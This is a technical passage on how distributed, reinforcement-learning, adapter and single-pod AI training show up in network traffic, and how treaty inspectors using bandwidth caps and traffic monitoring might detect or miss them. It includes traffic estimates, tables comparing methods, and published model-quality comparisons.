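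Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to train Llama 3.1 8B on their two-node cluster, with 500 steps between synchronisations. Traffic between the nodes fell from more than 10 TB in the ordinary run to about 100 GB. The ordinary run had sent a steady 2 GB/s, but the DiLoCo run sent nothing apart from occasional spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s. Those spikes were still at least 15,000 times the average traffic rate of their text-serving run.

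The graphs average the readings over five minutes, so each spike probably represents 45–60 GB, which the link may have carried in a much shorter burst at a higher rate. The ordinary run used for comparison had full sharding, which increased its traffic and accounts for part of the hundredfold reduction.

DiLoCo also makes the level of a bandwidth cap more important. For DeepSeek-R1, every 83 minutes of computing would be followed by an exchange that takes 16 days at 1 MB/s but only three hours at 125 MB/s. At 125 MB/s, training with DiLoCo would run at about a third of full speed, while ordinary data-parallel training would run about a thousand times slower than full speed.

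### Smaller and steadier exchanges

Later versions reduce the bursts of traffic as well as the average. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divide the model into fragments of several layers and synchronise them at different times. With two fragments and 100 steps between synchronisations, the workers might exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The workers keep training while the data is in transit, and they send each number in four bits. In simulations of training a 100-billion-parameter model, workers needed links of 1–5 Gb/s to spend 95% of their time computing, compared with 300 Gb/s for ordinary data parallelism.

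Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) takes this further. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so workers never go long without communicating or send the whole model at once. The method was designed mainly to keep training going when hardware fails. Workers don't wait for one another, and they don't normally exchange data directly. Each sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, merges whatever has arrived in time and sends back the result.

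An inspector who monitored only the links between accelerators could miss this exchange entirely, so the inspector must also monitor links to the synchroniser. Each worker still sends and receives about one model's worth of data in each direction every 24 steps, and users' requests don't affect this total. The embedding layer forms a much larger fragment than the others, so one larger transfer recurs every 24 steps.

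The table applies the published settings to a model with 671 billion weights and 10-second steps.

| Method | Sent in each exchange | Time between exchanges | Average each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1,342 GB | 10 s | 134 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 1,342 GB | 83 minutes | 270 MB/s |
| 24 fragments, one per step | 56 GB | 10 s | 5.6 GB/s |
| The same, at four bits per number | 14 GB | 10 s | 1.4 GB/s |

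The steadier method is harder to recognise by its timing but sends more data. With 24 fragments at two bytes per number, a worker sends about 20 times as much per hour as with DiLoCo, and a cap or a byte counter would easily detect that much traffic.

Another variant weakens the evidence from communication partners. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with "gossip", in which workers mix their weights with one another and reach only approximate agreement. An observer could no longer assume that every copy of the model takes part in one complete all-reduce. The paper tests this on models with up to about a billion parameters.

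### How large these runs have become

Long-distance training can work without low-communication methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. The companies can afford much faster links. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed it reached in a single data centre. A job that synchronises at every step across sites is easier to detect at the edge of the building than a job confined to one site, because its gradients have to leave the building.

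Companies have a reason to spread a training run across several sites because electricity is easier to supply in smaller blocks. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes dividing a 10-gigawatt run into ten blocks of about one gigawatt.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gb/s network, which appears to be the largest low-communication run by number of parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 Gb/s. According to the accompanying paper, the eight workers ran about as fast as they would have in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the researchers did not try to reserve extra bandwidth for either method.

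*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail a run with 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round over the internet, usually with eight B200 GPUs each. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps, between exchanges, and each exchange took 70 seconds on average. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with only 10 billion weights, trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, but each exchange took 8.3 minutes.

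Compression accounts for much of the difference. From every block of 4,096 numbers, Covenant's participants send only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This comes to about 0.22 bits per weight, so each participant uploads roughly 2 GB per round. They keep what they leave out and add it to the next round's outer gradient.

Outgoing traffic averages about 1.6 MB/s over the whole round, close to the 1.4 MB/s estimated for the tokens of a 72-GPU node serving DeepSeek-R1, so its volume alone would not distinguish this kind of training from a busy service.

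The traffic is also asymmetric, unlike that of an all-reduce. Each participant uploads its data to a commercial storage service and downloads everyone else's, so it receives up to 19 times as much as it sends. Flow records would show each machine in contact with the storage service but not with the other participants. The remaining evidence is a pattern at the edge of each node, where an upload of nearly constant size and a much larger download recur about every 21 minutes. An observer with access to several participants could also see that their exchanges coincide.

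Training the model took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, at about six operations per weight per token. This is about half the level at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

### The cost in model quality

The first DiLoCo experiments showed little loss of model quality, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. With eight workers and 500 steps between exchanges, a 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism using the same amount of text and time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

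*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares the newer method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, the newer method scored 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, and ordinary training scored 67.8 and 56.2. Sending four bits per number instead of 16 raised a smaller model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but sending two bits raised it by 32%. Covenant's method also sends two bits per number, but it carries what it leaves out into later rounds.

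The evidence at larger sizes is less controlled. The table compares Covenant-72B with two models trained in ordinary data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
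| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the training text and recipes. They may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of those from the effect of rare, compressed exchanges. It does show that a model trained this way can be broadly competitive with older models of its size, including Llama 2, from 2023.

For an inspector, the number of workers matters as much as the size of the model. Covenant had at most 20 contributors per round, and Google's researchers found slightly worse results with 16 workers than with eight on a 2-billion-parameter model. With so few workers, a developer using tens of thousands of chips would have to put thousands in each worker. Those chips would still need fast links, and if a worker held several copies of the model, the copies would exchange gradients at every step. Low-communication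 training at that scale is therefore a much greater problem for inspectors who monitor traffic at the edge of a site than for those who monitor it at the edge of a node or rack. This would no longer hold if developers had better methods for coordinating thousands of small workers.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is the same work as serving and often uses most of the computation. A separate group of chips, the trainer, updates the weights and sends them to the chips that generate the rollouts.

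Traffic within the group of chips that generates rollouts looks like serving traffic because those chips are, in every technical respect, serving the model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses the same software library to generate rollouts and to serve customers. In that system, the trainer and inference chips are in separate pools, and the trainer sends new weights to every inference copy over a fast connection between the pools.

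*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system for training AI agents in which the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights after every step to six inference engines running on 24 GPUs. Each update takes 15–18 seconds. The network could deliver the bytes to each receiving node in about 0.7 seconds, but gathering, converting and loading the weights takes longer. The trainer sends one layer of about 5 GB at a time, in messages of at most 1 GiB, so an observer would see a series of short bursts.

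The duration of a weight update varies widely between systems. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes sending updated weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds, for models with up to a trillion weights. Existing software could take tens to hundreds of seconds for a model that large. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that its new system cut the time for an update from minutes to less than a second. Because the peak rate of an update depends heavily on the software, the volume and recurrence of updates are better evidence.

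A serving copy normally keeps the weights it has loaded, but in reinforcement learning the running copies repeatedly receive new ones. If a system like FlashNext-RL updated its copies every ten minutes, each copy would receive 144 complete sets of weights a day. That would be 37 TB a day, or about 430 MB/s on average, compared with 260 GB for a single load.

Several other features distinguish the updates from ordinary loading:

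- They come from the chips doing the training, whereas a service usually loads weights from storage.
- All the inference copies receive them at about the same time.
- Text generation may pause. In Laguna's system, each update also clears the KV caches, since the new weights would produce different ones.

Expert rebalancing in a service also moves weights at regular intervals, but usually only some of them and between the serving chips themselves.

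Systems can also differ in how they send new weights from training chips to inference chips. Many gather the weights on one training chip, which sends them to one chip in each inference group. *fabric-lib* instead calculates a fixed schedule at the start, with many training chips sending directly to many inference chips. This makes the burst harder to spot on any one link, but each training chip still sends the same parts of the model to the same inference chips at every update. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes an asynchronous mode in which inference copies keep generating while new weights arrive in the background, so an observer can't rely on seeing a pause in generation.

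Compression weakens this evidence considerably. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a method that sends only the changed weights and reconstructs the new model exactly. It cuts the data by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with further compression. If the largest reduction held for the 260 GB model, each update would carry 2.6 GB. At 125 MB/s, an update would take 21 seconds instead of 35 minutes, so a cap at that level would barely slow the updates. At 1 MB/s, it would still take 43 minutes.

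The best place to look for updates is the boundary between the trainer and the inference copies. If the trainer contains several copies of the model, gradients also pass between those copies. An inspector who measures only the inference pool would see the updates arrive but not the training that produced them.

Some systems have no such boundary because the same GPUs alternate between generating text and training. According to *SparseRL-Sync*, the new weights then usually stay within each node. A short recording during the generation phase would look like serving. A recording long enough to include a training phase would also show gradients crossing between nodes, if more than one node holds a copy of the model.

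An agreement that limits the share of computing used for training has to specify whether reinforcement learning rollouts count as training. Otherwise, a company could count only the chips that update the model and report that it was mostly doing inference, even though all the computing served to improve a model.

### Adapter training

Developers who want to customise a model often leave its original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds two thin matrices, called an adapter, beside a large one. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has one matrix of 8,192 by 16 and another of 16 by 8,192. Together they have 262,144 weights, or 0.4% of the original 67 million.

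If adapters add the same proportion to a 70-billion-parameter model, the developer trains 280 million weights. The gradient is 560 MB instead of 140 GB, about the size of the KV cache for a 1,700-token prompt to the same model. With 64 copies on eight chips each, every chip holds 70 MB of the gradient and sends

2 × 63/64 × 70 MB ≈ 138 MB per step

instead of 34.5 GB. On a 400 Gb/s link this takes about three milliseconds. A switch that samples one packet in 10,000 would record about three packets of it, compared with 860 for full training. Detailed flow records at the edge of the node could still show a small exchange of constant size, in both directions, at every step.

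Inside the node, adapter training resembles prefill even more closely than full training does. About half the work of an ordinary backward pass is computing gradients for the activations, and the other half is computing gradients for the weights. Adapter training freezes the original weights, so the chips can skip nearly all of the work on weight gradients. Training then takes about twice as much computation per token as serving, instead of three times. The tensor-parallel traffic per token is also twice as high as in serving, so the traffic per unit of computation is the same. In both cases, each chip running at full speed would send about 90 GB/s to the others in its node.

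The effect of a bandwidth cap again depends on its level. The eight chips of a node together send 1.1 GB per step. At 1 MB/s that takes 18 minutes, about 110 times as long as a 10-second step. At 125 MB/s it takes less than nine seconds, so training could continue at nearly full speed.

An adapter changes an existing model and doesn't replace the long pretraining run that produced it, so missing an adapter job may be acceptable under an agreement that only prohibits training new large models. It would matter more if the agreement also restricted improvements to existing models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name both LoRA and reinforcement learning as methods that might defeat interconnect limits, and recommend testing whether someone could use LoRA for pretraining as well.

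### Training inside one pod

If all the copies of a model fit inside one pod, their gradients never leave it. A small enough job may use only one copy, so there is no exchange between copies. Even a tap on the pod's internal links would then pick up only the extra traffic of the backward pass, such as gradients returning along a pipeline.

The amount of training that fits in a pod grows with the pod's computing power. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, a 72-GPU rack needs 40 days for 10^24 operations. One of Nvidia's planned 576-GPU racks would need five days, and could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 50 days.

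The largest runs have used more than one pod. According to *multicluster training*, a set of notes on how companies combine clusters, Google has placed a copy of a model in each of its "superpods" and used data parallelism between them. An observer at the edge of a superpod could then detect the gradients.

A training job that stays inside one pod sends no gradients across the pod's edge, but some other signs of training remain there. Suppose a 72-GPU rack spends its 40 days training a 70-billion-parameter model. It would process about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 690,000 per second. At two bytes per token, it would read text at 1.4 MB/s, the same as the estimate for tokens served by a 72-GPU node, but it would send no answers out. The incoming stream also disappears if the operator stores the text on the pod's own disks.

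Checkpoints are easier to recognise if they leave the pod, because each one for this model would be 560 GB at eight bytes per weight. They may travel over a separate storage network, which the inspector would also have to monitor. The finished weights don't have to leave the pod, since the operator could serve the new model from the same rack.

An inspector would have to tap the rack's fast internal links to detect gradients in these runs. If that is impractical, the inspector would need evidence from power readings or protected counters on the chips.
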